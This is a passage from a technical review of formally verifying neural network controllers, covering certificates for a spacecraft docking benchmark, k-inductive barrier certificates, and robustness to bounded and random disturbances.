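The controllers learned to dock easily but did not consistently stay safe. The smallest network always kept to the speed limit but rarely docked, and the largest still broke the limit in 8 per cent of its runs. Mandal and colleagues conclude that it should be feasible to prove that a controller docks, but difficult to train one that provably both docks and stays safe. They also observed that the deputy often spiralled around the chief, which makes it hard to find a property suitable for induction.

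They chose the 20-unit layers for the controller and the 30-unit layers for the certificate by experiment, looking for the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time.

### Results for single certificates

The group compared filtered certificates with plain ones on five tasks and ran five independent trials of each method per task. The times below are averages over successful trials.

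| Starting positions | Plain: successes | Plain: time | Filtered: successes | Filtered: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| within ±2 m | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| within ±3 m | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| within ±4 m | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – |
| within ±5 m | 0 of 5 | – | 0 of 5 | – |

Filtering clearly helped at ±1 and ±2 metres. At ±3 metres, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The plain method follows the approach of Edwards and colleagues, but the group wrote their own implementation instead of using the existing tool, Fossil, because its conditions and verifier differ from theirs. The comparison isolates the effect of filtering but does not show how well Fossil would have done.

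Every successful trial finished within about three hours, a quarter of the time limit. The failed trials were therefore probably not close to success, and a somewhat longer limit might have made little difference.

### Chaining several certificates

A compositional certificate extends the proof outwards in stages. Suppose a controller π₀ and its network N₀ have a proof for starting positions within ±3 metres. The next pair, π₁ and N₁, covers starting positions within ±5 metres. π₁ only has to bring the deputy to a state with N₀ ≤ β, because the proof for π₀ covers the rest of the way to docking. A further pair then aims for the states with N₁ ≤ β, and so on.

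In general, stage i has its own initial, goal and unsafe sets, which must meet these requirements:

- The initial sets never shrink from one stage to the next, and the last one is the initial set of the whole task.
- The unsafe sets never grow, and the last one is the unsafe set of the whole task. Every earlier unsafe set therefore contains it.
- The goal of stage 0 is the docking square. For i > 0, the goal of stage i consists of the docking square and all states outside the unsafe set of stage i − 1 with Nᵢ₋₁ ≤ β.

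Each new stage must either enlarge the initial set or shrink the unsafe set. Mandal and colleagues give no rule for choosing the intermediate sets and leave finding one to future work. In their experiments, the unsafe boundary was always one metre beyond the starting positions, so both sets changed at every stage.

A switch chooses the controller. If the deputy is not already docked, the switch finds the smallest i for which the initial set of stage i contains the starting state, and uses πᵢ until the deputy reaches that stage's goal. It then changes to πᵢ₋₁ and continues down the chain one stage at a time until the deputy docks. For example, if the starting positions for π₀ to π₄ extend to ±3, ±5, ±7, ±9 and ±11 metres, a deputy that starts at (6, 0) begins with π₂, and the switch never uses π₃ or π₄.

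### Why the handover is safe

Suppose that πᵢ takes over in a state where Nᵢ ≤ β. The certificate for stage i guarantees that the deputy reaches the stage's goal without entering the stage's unsafe set. At the goal, the deputy has either docked or reached a state outside the unsafe set of stage i − 1 where Nᵢ₋₁ ≤ β.

This is enough for the certificate for πᵢ₋₁ to apply, because its proof only requires the run to start in a safe state with Nᵢ₋₁ ≤ β. The state does not have to belong to the initial set of stage i − 1, which matters because every initial state is at rest, while the deputy is usually moving when one controller hands over to the next. The same argument applies to πᵢ₋₁, πᵢ₋₂ and so on down to π₀, which docks. If a handover state already belongs to the next stage's goal, the switch moves on to the following controller. There are finitely many stages, and each takes finitely many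 steps, so the deputy docks in finite time. No state on the way is unsafe, because every stage avoids a set that contains the original unsafe set.

At each intermediate goal, the next certificate in the chain begins to apply. Like a single certificate, the chain guarantees nothing after the deputy reaches the docking square.

### How to define the intermediate goals

Each stage's goal depends only on the previous stage's certificate, which can make the task harder than necessary. Suppose π₄ brings the deputy to a state where N₃ is above β but N₂ is below it. Controller π₂ could take over safely from there, but the state is not a goal state for stage 4, so N₄ has to keep decreasing until the deputy reaches a state with N₃ ≤ β.

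Mandal and colleagues considered adding the previous stage's goal to each new goal, which would turn such states into goal states and leave a smaller region for the new certificate to cover. But checking whether a state belongs to the goal would then require all the earlier networks. The decrease query has to check both s and s′, so it needs two copies of each network that defines the goal. With the simpler rule, the query has about 280 ReLUs at every stage after the first: 40 for the controller, 120 for the new certificate and 120 for the previous one. With the larger goals, it would have about 640 by the fifth stage. They judged that this growth would quickly make verification too computationally demanding, so they kept the simpler rule.

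### Results for chains

The group used two stages to obtain certificates for ±4 metres, where single certificates had always failed. They trained ten such chains, two from each of their five certificates for ±2 metres, and all ten passed verification, so the extensions did not depend on one good starting certificate. The second stage took between 1.6 and 5.8 hours, so the difficulty varied considerably.

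The largest certified region was ±11 metres, with five stages. The published times are cumulative, so subtracting consecutive times gives the time for each stage.

| Stage | Starting positions | Successful trials | Fastest trial | Average successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | within ±3 m | 2 of 5 | 3,650 s | 6,645 s |
| 1 | within ±5 m | 5 of 5 | 2,876 s | 7,066 s |
| 2 | within ±7 m | 5 of 5 | 2,632 s | 3,645 s |
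| 3 | within ±9 m | 5 of 5 | 3,761 s | 6,855 s |
| 4 | within ±11 m | 5 of 5 | 7,722 s | 14,941 s |

Mandal and colleagues report a time of 20,641 seconds, or about 5.7 hours, which is the sum of the fastest trials at each stage. Achieving it requires running five trials at every stage, ideally in parallel, and continuing from the one that finishes first. The average times add up to about 10.9 hours, even without the three failed trials at the first stage.

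A chain that began at ±2 metres avoided this unreliable first stage. It reached ±10 metres in five stages, taking 18,137 seconds at best, and every trial at every stage succeeded. Smaller extensions did not save time, as going from ±3 to ±7 metres took 9,158 seconds in two-metre steps and 11,878 seconds in one-metre steps.

### How much the proof covers

The certified square is 22 metres wide. A disc with a radius of 150 metres, the benchmark's original starting distance, has about 146 times the area. At two metres per stage, a chain from ±3 to ±150 metres would need about 75 stages, and the time per stage might not stay constant, since the step from ±9 to ±11 metres already took about twice as long as the one before.

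The k-induction proofs by Mandal and colleagues covered a larger region, ±25 metres, but showed only that the deputy soon gets closer to the chief or slows down. The certificates prove that it docks and that it never leaves the verified region on the way, because positions beyond the boundary count as unsafe and the decrease query rules out any step to them.

The deputy is at rest in every initial state. The proof also applies to moving states with N ≤ β, which must include every state the certified runs pass through before docking. The group does not report how large this set is, so it is unclear how fast the deputy could be moving at the start and still have a guarantee.

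It is also unclear whether the proofs cover the benchmark's speed limit. Mandal and colleagues name the limit in their introduction as one of the properties their method can verify, and in an appendix they include states above it in the unsafe set. But their description of the experiments defines the unsafe set only by position. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, state that they use the same sets, but they allow up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, while the benchmark allows only about 0.2 this close to the chief. Haoze Wu is an author of both papers, so the 2024 experiments may have used a similar simplified limit. If so, the proofs would not show that the deputy keeps to the benchmark's limit.

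*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of a research programme that worked with the Stanford group, describes the result as a proof that the deputy docks, and never at an unsafe speed. It calls this a state-of-the-art achievement but adds that such methods are still limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics.

### A very loose limit on the docking time

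The certificate also limits the number of steps before docking. If N never falls below −10 outside the goal, the limit for a single certificate is

(β − min N)/ε = (1 + 10)/10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁸ steps.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark's sampling period as one second. At this rate, 1.1 × 10⁸ steps take about three and a half years, and a chain of five certificates could take five times as long. In the simulations, most controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average, or about a minute.

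The value −10 is an assumption about the network. The filter sets V to −10 at goal states, but the bound depends on the smallest value that N takes outside the goal, which the group does not report. If that minimum were 0, for example, the limit would be 10⁷ steps, or about four months.

The bound is loose mainly because ε is tiny, which also makes the solver's numerical tolerance matter. The training target was a decrease of 10⁻⁴ per step. If the verifier could confirm this decrease everywhere, the bound would drop to 110,000 steps, or about 31 hours. This would not require retraining, since the verifier can check a larger ε on a finished certificate.

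Wang and colleagues show that a much larger decrease is possible, at least for a small region. They trained filtered certificates for starting positions within ±1 metre, increasing ε until training failed. The largest ε that worked was 10⁻², for which the same calculation gives 1,100 steps, or about 18 minutes. They also simulated 10,000 starting states, and the controller always docked within 200 steps, even with small random disturbances at every step.

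### Which controllers the proof applies to

The counterexample-guided loop also retrains the controller, so the proof applies only to the final controllers and the switch that chooses between them. A verified chain for ±11 metres contains five different controllers.

The loop's loss consists only of L₁ and L₂, so it does not reward docking quickly or saving fuel. The controllers may keep some of this behaviour from their initial training, but nothing in the loop preserves it. The simulations in the table above used controllers that had not gone through the loop, so they do not show how the verified ones perform. The group reports no simulations of the final controllers.

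### Later work on the same task

The work by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They used the same controller size, filter values, verifier and time limit, but a larger certificate network, with layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. Their baseline, trained without their new methods, also passed verification. However, the two papers share an author, and the later one covers only the smallest of the original regions and no chains. The code that Mandal and colleagues published is a better starting point for repeating the proofs, because Wang and colleagues reprint the faulty formulas for the dynamics.

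Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a different method on the docking task. Their controllers are digital circuits that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. Their procedure computes, step by step, which states the spacecraft can reach. If some of these may be unsafe, it searches for other actions that avoid the danger, going back to earlier steps if a change at the last step would be too late. It then changes the action only in the affected cells. They certified three docking controllers as safe until docking. The one with the most unsafe behaviour in tests required changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

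Kresse and colleagues object that retraining changes a controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. In the loop used by Mandal and colleagues, the final verification rules out new failures of the certified properties, but other behaviour, such as fuel use, may still get worse. Repairing individual cells avoids most of this risk, but it requires a controller made of cells, which the small ReLU networks of the 2024 study are not.

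Other researchers have returned to larger networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a docking controller with two layers of 256 tanh units, the size used in the original benchmark, but covers only a fixed horizon of 40 steps. That may be too short to prove docking, since even the fastest controller in the 2024 simulations needed 50 steps on average.

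## Barrier functions that may rise for a few steps, 2018 to 2026

An ordinary barrier certificate B proves safety by one-step induction, showing that if B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 at the next step. A function can fail this test even though the system is safe, just as a true property can fail the induction step of k-induction when k = 1. A k-inductive barrier certificate may rise for a few steps, as long as it has come back down after k steps.

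Bak (2018), in *t-Barrier Certificates*, first combined k-induction with barrier certificates for systems in continuous time. Such systems have no "next step", so a duration t replaces the k steps. The aim is to show that a run that has stayed on the safe side of the barrier for time t will remain there. Wherever a run could cross the barrier outwards, Bak's method computes where that run was during the preceding time t. If the run was not on the safe side for that whole period, the crossing is not a counterexample. Anand notes in a thesis on barrier certificates that the method checks a barrier function the user supplies and does not search for one.

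In *Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems via k-Inductive Barrier Certificates* (2021), Anand, Murali and colleagues adapted the idea to discrete time and searched for the functions automatically.

### The conditions and why they prove safety

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, state the conditions in a form that asks slightly less of B than the original. Here ε is the largest rise allowed in one step, not a required fall as in the earlier certificates. A function B is a k-inductive barrier certificate if

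- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s,
- B(s) > (k − 1)·ε for every unsafe state s,
- B rises by at most ε in one step from every state with B(s) ≤ (k − 1)·ε, and
- B is no higher after k steps than before, from every state with B(s) ≤ 0.

These conditions guarantee safety for any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … from an initial state. Since B(s₀) ≤ 0, the fourth condition gives B(sₖ) ≤ 0. Applying the condition again at sₖ, and so on, shows that B is at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and every later multiple of k. Between these steps, B rises by at most ε per step for at most k − 1 steps, so it never exceeds (k − 1)·ε. B is higher than that in every unsafe state, so the run never reaches one.

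The proof uses the third condition only at states where B is at most (k − 2)·ε, because the fourth condition covers the last step of each group. Wooding and colleagues likewise note that for k = 2 both step conditions need to hold only where B ≤ 0. The original definition imposed both conditions on all states, which suits sum-of-squares optimisation but makes certificates harder to find.

### The small system with k = 2

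In the small system (x, y) → (y, x/2), runs start with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 3 are unsafe. Consider

B = |x| + 0.8·|y| − 1.8.

This is not an ordinary barrier certificate. At (0, 2.25) it equals 0, but at the next state, (2.25, 0), it is 0.45. With k = 2 and ε = 0.6, however, it meets all four conditions:

- In the initial set, B is at most 1 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 0.
- On unsafe states, B is at least 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, which is above (k − 1)·ε = 0.6.
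- One step changes B by 0.2·|y| − 0.6·|x|. Where B ≤ 0.6, |y| is at most 3, so the rise is at most 0.6.
- Two steps halve both x and y, so B cannot be higher than before.

The system also has ordinary certificates. Changing the weight on |y| from 0.8 to 1 gives |x| + |y| − 2, which never rises. More generally, B = |x| + c·|y| − (1 + c) is an ordinary certificate when c is at least 1 and below 2. With k = 2, any c from about 0.70 up to 2 works, so a training procedure has a wider range of valid weights to find.

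### A definition closer to plain k-induction

Anand and colleagues also gave a definition without ε. It requires B > 0 on unsafe states and a proof by plain k-induction that B ≤ 0 throughout every run.

In the small system with k = 2, the function B = |x| − 2 satisfies this definition, even though it does not depend on the waiting command y. If |x| ≤ 2 and the next position, y, also satisfies |y| ≤ 2, then the position after that is x/2, and |x/2| ≤ 1. The function fails the conditions with ε because it rises by |y| from (0, y), and |y| can be arbitrarily large.

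Anand shows the same difference with a system of six numbered states. The system starts at 2, moves to 5, then moves to 3 and stays there. State 6 is unsafe. A linear function that is higher at 6 than at 2 must also be higher at 3 than at 2, so it fails the k-step condition for every k ≥ 2. The linear function x − 5 satisfies the conditions without ε for k = 2.

### What the extra steps gain

Letting a barrier function rise for a few steps does not make any more discrete-time systems provably safe. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out that every safe discrete-time system has an ordinary barrier certificate. One is the function that equals 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. It never rises along a run, since the successor of a reachable state is reachable. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) similarly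 states that a k-inductive certificate exists exactly when the system is safe.

The function in this argument is useless in practice, because writing it down requires knowing which states are reachable. A larger k helps because a simpler function may be enough. *A Scenario Approach for Synthesizing k-Inductive Barrier Certificates*, by Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, describes this as a trade-off in which the certificates can be polynomials of lower degree, but the constraints on them become more complex and are no longer convex.

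An electrical circuit in Anand's thesis illustrates the trade-off. Its state is a current i and a voltage v, and the current starts between 0 and 0.5 and must stay below 1. Using sum-of-squares optimisation, Anand and colleagues found no ordinary certificate of the form c₁·i² + c₂·v² + c₃, but they found a k-inductive one with k = 6 in about 20 seconds. For the definition without ε, they found one with k = 3 using the solver dReal.

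One more term would have made the larger k unnecessary. With the published constants, the function

i² + 0.1875·i·v + 0.0625·v²

shrinks to exactly 0.875 times its value at every step. It is at most 0.41 on initial states and at least 0.85 on unsafe ones, so subtracting 0.41 gives an ordinary barrier certificate. The failure at k = 1 was due to the missing product i·v and not to the circuit.

A k-inductive certificate can also be converted into an ordinary one if its k-step condition holds at all states. Let W(s) be the largest value of B over s and the next k − 1 states. One step later, the only new value in this comparison is B after k steps, which is no larger than B(s), so W never rises. For the small system with k = 2,

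W = max(|x| + 0.8·|y|, |y| + 0.4·|x|) − 1.8

is an ordinary certificate. But W contains a copy of the controller for every step it looks ahead. The extra steps have moved from the query into the certificate.

### Learned controllers with noisy sensors

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied k-inductive certificates to neural network controllers in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*. They assumed that sensors make errors, so at each step the controller receives s + δ instead of the true state s, where δ is random noise and each of its components lies between −r and r. A proof of safety has to cover every possible sequence of errors.

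They used the definition without ε. Its induction step is awkward to train on, so they replaced it with a stronger inequality. For k = 2 this is

B(s₂) ≤ τ₀·B(s₀) + τ₁·B(s₁), with τ₀, τ₁ ≥ 0.

If B(s₀) and B(s₁) are both at most 0, so is the right-hand side, and therefore so is B(s₂).

The four test systems were Cartpole and Pendulum, from a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks, and Tora and B1, two common benchmarks in safety verification. The certificates were ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. In the table, "not found" means no certificate passed within the time limit, and a dash means Zhi and colleagues report no attempt.

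| System | Noise r | k = 1 | k = 2 | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0 | proved | – | 0 |
| Cartpole | 0.01 | not found | proved | 0 |
| Cartpole | 0.03 | not found | – | 207 |
| Pendulum | 0 | proved | – | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.01 | not found | – | 675 |
| Pendulum | 0.03 | not found | – | 720 |
| Tora | 0 | proved | – | 0 |
| Tora | 0.02 | not found | proved | 0 |
| Tora | 0.04 | not found | – | 1,113 |
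| B1 | 0 | proved | – | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | proved | – | 0 |
| B1 | 0.2 | not found | – | 43 |

Where simulations failed, the system was unsafe, so no certificate could exist. Of the cases where k = 1 failed, a proof was still possible in two, and k = 2 succeeded in both.

The conditions for k = 1 and k = 2 differ in more than the number of steps, however. For k = 1, Zhi and colleagues required B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) at every state, with λ > 0, so B also had to shrink on unsafe states. If an unsafe state is its own successor, no function can satisfy this, even if no run from the initial set reaches that state. The k = 2 inequality doesn't have this problem, which may explain some of its advantage.

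### Bounds on the probability of safety

When a system is not safe under every sequence of errors, Zhi and colleagues calculate bounds on the probability that it stays safe forever. For the lower bound, B is never negative and is at least 1 on unsafe states. Its expected value may rise by at most c in one step and may not rise over k steps. Then

P(safe forever) ≥ 1 − k·B(s₀) − k(k − 1)·c/2.

This formula comes from *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2022). For k = 2, one can follow the even and odd steps of a run separately. The probability that B ever reaches 1 is at most B(s₀) on an even step and at most B(s₀) + c on an odd step, so the probability of failure is at most 2B(s₀) + c. For a noisy version of the circuit, Anand and colleagues obtained k = 2, B(s₀) ≤ 0.029 and c = 0.0001, which guarantees safety with a probability of at least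 94.19 per cent. An ordinary certificate with the same B(s₀) would guarantee 97.1 per cent, but a search for ordinary certificates of the same degree found none that gave a meaningful bound.

In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, certificates with k = 2 took about 25 per cent less time to train and check than those with k = 1. For example, the time for the lower bound fell from 587 to 314 seconds on B1 and from 2,319 to 1,876 seconds on Cartpole. The bounds were looser with k = 2, as expected from the factor k in the formula.

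The upper bounds are less reliable. For k = 1, the theorem requires the expected value of B to grow by a fixed factor at each step until the system becomes unsafe, while B stays between 0 and 1. The probability of staying safe is then at most 1 − B(s₀). The printed theorem also makes B lower on unsafe states than on initial states, which contradicts this growth, so the unsafe and initial states were probably swapped by mistake.

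For k steps, the formula uses k·B(s₀) in place of B(s₀), and the resulting upper bound on safety can be wrong even under the corrected conditions. Suppose that a system moves from s₀ to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe state, and then stays there. Let B be 0.09 at s₀, 1 at the unsafe state and 0 at the safe one. These values meet the corrected conditions for k = 2 and c = 0, and the formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.18, or 82 per cent, on the probability of staying safe. The true probability is 90 per cent. The error arises because the formula adds the probabilities of failure at even and odd steps, which counts the same failing run twice. Double counting is harmless in the lower bound on safety, which needs only an overestimate of the risk, but the upper bound needs an underestimate. Zhi and colleagues report that their bounds enclosed the simulation results,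 but this does not make the theorem correct.

### Certificates from one recorded run

A verifier normally needs the equations of the dynamics. Wooding and colleagues showed how to replace them with one recorded run and a "dictionary", a list of terms that includes every term in the true equations. They write the dynamics as s′ = A·D(s), where D(s) contains the dictionary terms and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. Each recorded step gives linear equations for A, and enough independent steps determine it. In the small system, we might know only that the next waiting command is some multiple of x. A single recorded step from x = 1 to a command of 0.5 would show that the multiple is 0.5.

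The main example has two state variables, and its equations contain exponentials and squared sines and cosines. The dictionary has six terms, one of them irrelevant, and the recorded run has seven states. Wooding and colleagues set k = 2 and ε = 0.1 and trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 sampled states. dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate. After they added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained the network, dReal found no violation.

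They then tested the same function with k = 1, and it failed. They conclude that only the k-inductive conditions made a valid solution possible. This holds for that function, but it does not rule out an ordinary certificate. If the system is safe, one must exist, although it may need more than four hidden units. They do not report training a network for k = 1 in this example.

The violation is also very small. Near (0.639, −2), the published function B, with its rounded coefficients, rises from about −0.201 to −0.198. This state breaks the rule that B must never rise, but it satisfies the weaker rule that B must not become positive, which is enough for safety.

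The proof also assumes that the recorded data contain no noise, so the recovered equations are exact. Measurement errors would change A, and the verifier would then check a slightly different system. Wooding and colleagues suggest that existing work on noisy data could extend the method. They also assume that no step leaves the region they verified, in which both variables lie between −2 and 2. Under the published equations, however, a run from the initial state (1.5, −1) leaves the region at step 11, and the certificate guarantees nothing after that.

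The paper's other two examples are a system with polynomial dynamics and a pendulum. For the polynomial system, the loop took seven rounds to find a certificate with k = 3 and two hidden units. For the pendulum, it found one with k = 2 and 32 hidden units, in the eighth round according to the text but after one retraining according to the figure caption. The pendulum has a simple linear controller and the paper's other two systems have no controller, so the method has not yet been tried on a learned controller.

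### What a k-step query costs

The k-step condition requires k copies of the controller and the dynamics. The definition with ε needs only two copies of the certificate, one at the start and one at the end, whereas the definition without ε needs k + 1 copies because it refers to every state in between. The docking networks of 2024, with 40 ReLUs in the controller and 60 in the certificate, give an idea of the sizes:

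| Steps | ReLUs, definition with ε | ReLUs, definition without ε |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 160 | 160 |
| k = 2 | 200 | 260 |
| k = 3 | 240 | 360 |

These increases matter because the worst-case number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The verifier's bounds on the state also tend to widen with each step, which leaves more ReLUs undecided. Polynomial dynamics have a similar problem, since three quadratic steps together have degree eight. The circuit could use k = 6 with little computation because its dynamics are linear, so six steps together are also a linear map.

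A larger ε also makes the condition on unsafe states stricter, because B must exceed (k − 1)·ε on every one of them. In the small system, the smallest value of B on an unsafe state is 1.2, so with k = 2, ε must be less than 1.2.

The evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile for neural certificates comes from small systems with k = 2 and k = 3. The clearest measurement is the 25 per cent saving, but it concerns probability bounds, which became looser. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches by giving an ordinary certificate a somewhat larger network and the same computing time. Another way to keep each function simple is to use several at once, as in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025).

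### From safety to arrival

The four conditions prove only safety. A run that stays forever at one state with B ≤ 0 satisfies both step conditions, even if that state is outside the goal.

In their 2022 paper, Anand and colleagues also defined k-step certificates of liveness. Such a certificate is a function B that is never negative and is lower inside the goal than outside. From every state outside the goal, the expected value of B may rise by at most c in one step but must fall by at least some δ > 0 over k steps. A system with such a certificate reaches the goal with probability 1, however large c is. Anand and colleagues find polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares optimisation, without neural networks.

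In one example, the state moves at random among 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before it reaches the goal, 0. The linear function B = x + 0.09 starts at 0.29, and its expected value is 0.49 after one step, 0.29 after two and 0.19 after three. B therefore works with k = 3, although no linear function falls at every step.

For a system without randomness, the same idea can turn a safety certificate into a reach-while-avoid certificate, which proves both that the system stays safe and that it reaches the goal. The fourth condition must then require B to fall by at least δ over k steps from every state outside the goal where B ≤ 0. In the small system, with k = 2, two steps halve |x| + 0.8·|y|, which is above 0.08 outside the goal, so B falls by more than 0.04. B starts at or below 0 and is never less than −1.8, so every run reaches the goal within 90 steps.

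Neither Zhi and colleagues nor Wooding and colleagues train certificates of this kind. The k-step proofs for the docking spacecraft concerned a learned controller's progress, but they used hand-chosen measures of distance and speed and did not prove that the spacecraft would arrive.

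## When the dynamics are uncertain, random or shared between agents, 2022 to 2026

The docking proofs assume that a mathematical model gives the spacecraft's next state exactly and that the controller receives the true current state. Neither assumption fully holds for a real spacecraft, because its thrusters and sensors are imprecise. The proofs also cover only the states at successive time steps, so in principle the deputy could cross an unsafe region between two steps. Since 2022, researchers have trained neural certificates that allow for errors of limited size, random noise and the influence of other agents.

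### How much error a certificate tolerates

A certificate V has Lipschitz constant L if changing every coordinate of the state by at most d never changes V by more than L·d. Suppose that V falls by at least ε from s to the predicted next state s′, but the system actually moves to r, which differs from s′ by at most d in each coordinate. Then

V(s) − V(r) = (V(s) − V(s′)) + (V(s′) − V(r)) ≥ ε − L·d.

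The guaranteed fall shrinks from ε to ε − L·d, so the proof still works if d is below ε/L.

For the small system (x, y) → (y, x/2), the certificate |x| + 1.5·|y| has L = 2.5 and ε = 0.025, so it tolerates any error below 0.01 in each coordinate. But every run still reaches the goal if the errors are below 0.025. If both coordinates always come out too high by some larger amount d, a run can stay outside the goal forever at (4d, 3d). The calculation with L gives a smaller limit because it assumes that the smallest fall in the certificate and the most harmful error happen at the same step.

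The docking certificates of 2024 guarantee a fall of only ε = 10⁻⁷. Mandal and colleagues do not report L, but if it were 1, the tolerated error would be 0.1 micrometres in position and 0.1 micrometres per second in velocity. At full thrust, a thruster that is one per cent too strong causes a velocity error of about 0.0008 metres per second after one second, which is 8,000 times the tolerated error. Training aimed for a fall of 10⁻⁴, but the thruster's error would be about eight times too large even for that. The proofs therefore do not cover ordinary thrusters, although the controllers may still work with them.

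### Certificates for bounded disturbances

Wang and colleagues include the error in the definition of the certificate. The conditions on initial and unsafe states stay the same. For every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β, the decrease condition becomes

V(s) − V(r) ≥ ε for every r that differs from f(s, π(s)) by at most δ in each coordinate.

The earlier proof still works because V falls by at least ε at each step, no matter where the disturbance pushes the system. This holds even if an adversary who knows the current state chooses a new disturbance every time.

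As in the 2024 docking study, the controller comes from reinforcement learning and the counterexample-guided loop retrains it with the certificate. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of making the result robust:

- Adversarial training searches near each predicted next state for the point with the highest V, and penalises the networks if V does not fall enough even there. The search may miss the worst point.
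- A larger margin in the loss requires V to fall by ε + L·δ at the sampled states, using an upper estimate of L.
- A Lipschitz limit keeps the ordinary loss but adds a penalty if the estimate of L exceeds a chosen value τ.

The estimate of L is the product of the largest factors by which the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two inputs, so this product is an upper bound on L for Euclidean distance.

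After training, Marabou checked the robust condition itself, and a binary search found the largest δ for which it held. The disturbance adds one bounded variable per coordinate to the query, but no ReLUs.

One test was the docking task with starting positions within ±1 metre. The other was an inverted pendulum that starts within 0.3 radians of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 0.3 radians per second. The controller has to bring both values within 0.2 of zero. The pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, which Wang and colleagues enclosed between piecewise linear bounds. The table gives the average certified δ over five trials, and the success rates of the docking controllers in simulations with disturbances chosen to raise V as much as possible.

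| Training method | Pendulum: certified δ | Docking: certified δ | Docking: success at 0.03 | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 0.0086 | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 0.0081 | 0.0124 | 51% | 17% |
| Larger margin | 0.0062 | 0.0154 | 100% | 86% |
| Lipschitz limit | 0.0072 | 0.0163 | 100% | 83% |

The best methods roughly doubled the certified disturbance. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of "up to 4.6 times", but this comes from a single comparison on the pendulum, in which δ rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084. The baseline δ in that comparison was unusually low, about a third of the five-trial average.

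Adversarial training worked best on the pendulum, but on the docking task it did worse than ordinary training when the disturbance was 0.05, five times the size it had trained on. Each method's success rates are averages over only two models, so small differences mean little.

The docking results also show how conservative the calculation with L is. With τ = 1, L is at most 2 when the error is measured by its largest coordinate, because the state has four coordinates. Training used ε = 0.01, so the formula guarantees robustness only for δ below 0.005, while Marabou certified robustness for a δ more than three times as large.

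The formula also can't be relied on when V is a filtered certificate. The hand-set values, low on goal states and high on unsafe ones, make V jump at the edges of these sets, so V has no Lipschitz constant. For example, if the predicted next state is just inside the goal, V drops sharply there, but a tiny disturbance can leave the system just outside, where the network's value may be higher than before the step. The Marabou check avoids this problem if it applies the filters to the disturbed state r, because it then covers both sides of the edge.

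A δ of 0.0163 allows an error of 1.6 centimetres in position and 1.6 centimetres per second in velocity at every one-second step. Full thrust changes the velocity by 8.3 centimetres per second in one step, so the certificate would cover an error of almost a fifth of full thrust if there were no other errors. Wang and colleagues leave errors in the controller's output to future work, but the certificate already covers them if their effect on the next state stays within δ.

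Sensor errors are harder to convert this way. A small error in the measured position might make the controller reverse its thrust, which would change the next velocity by up to 17 centimetres per second. A proof would need a limit on how sharply the controller reacts to its inputs.

Other researchers have trained controllers and certificates together for systems subject to disturbances, using methods that do not require reinforcement learning. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses certificates that limit the effect of disturbances on the system's performance. The regions it certified with α,β-CROWN were up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on matrix inequalities. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami,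 2026) lets the size of the disturbance depend on the state, and its method was tested on six systems. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the safety controller during operation, with a guarantee that holds with a certain probability.

### When the disturbances are random

A system may not need protection against the worst disturbance at every step. In the docking simulations by Wang and colleagues, even the ordinary controllers always succeeded under random disturbances of up to 0.05. But some random disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, are usually small yet have no upper limit, so no δ covers them.

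For random dynamics, a certificate only has to fall on average. Suppose that V is never negative and that, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0,

- V(s) ≤ 1 for every initial state s,
- V(s) ≥ λ for every unsafe state s, and
- the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(s) − ε, for every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ λ.

Then a run from any initial state has probability at least 1 − 1/λ of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. To guarantee 95 per cent, for example, V must be at least 20 on unsafe states. Such a V is called a supermartingale certificate, after supermartingales, which are random processes whose expected next value is never higher than their current value.

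To derive the bound, let T be the first step at which a run enters the goal or V reaches λ. V starts at 1 or less, and its expected value falls by at least ε for each step taken before T. Since V is never negative, the expected value of T is at most 1/ε, so with probability 1 the run eventually enters the goal or V reaches λ.

When a run stops, the expected value of V is still at most 1. V is at least λ in every run that stops without reaching the goal, so these runs alone contribute at least λ·P(failure) to the expected value. So λ·P(failure) ≤ 1, and the probability of failure is at most 1/λ. A run that enters an unsafe state before reaching the goal always counts as a failure, because V is at least λ there.

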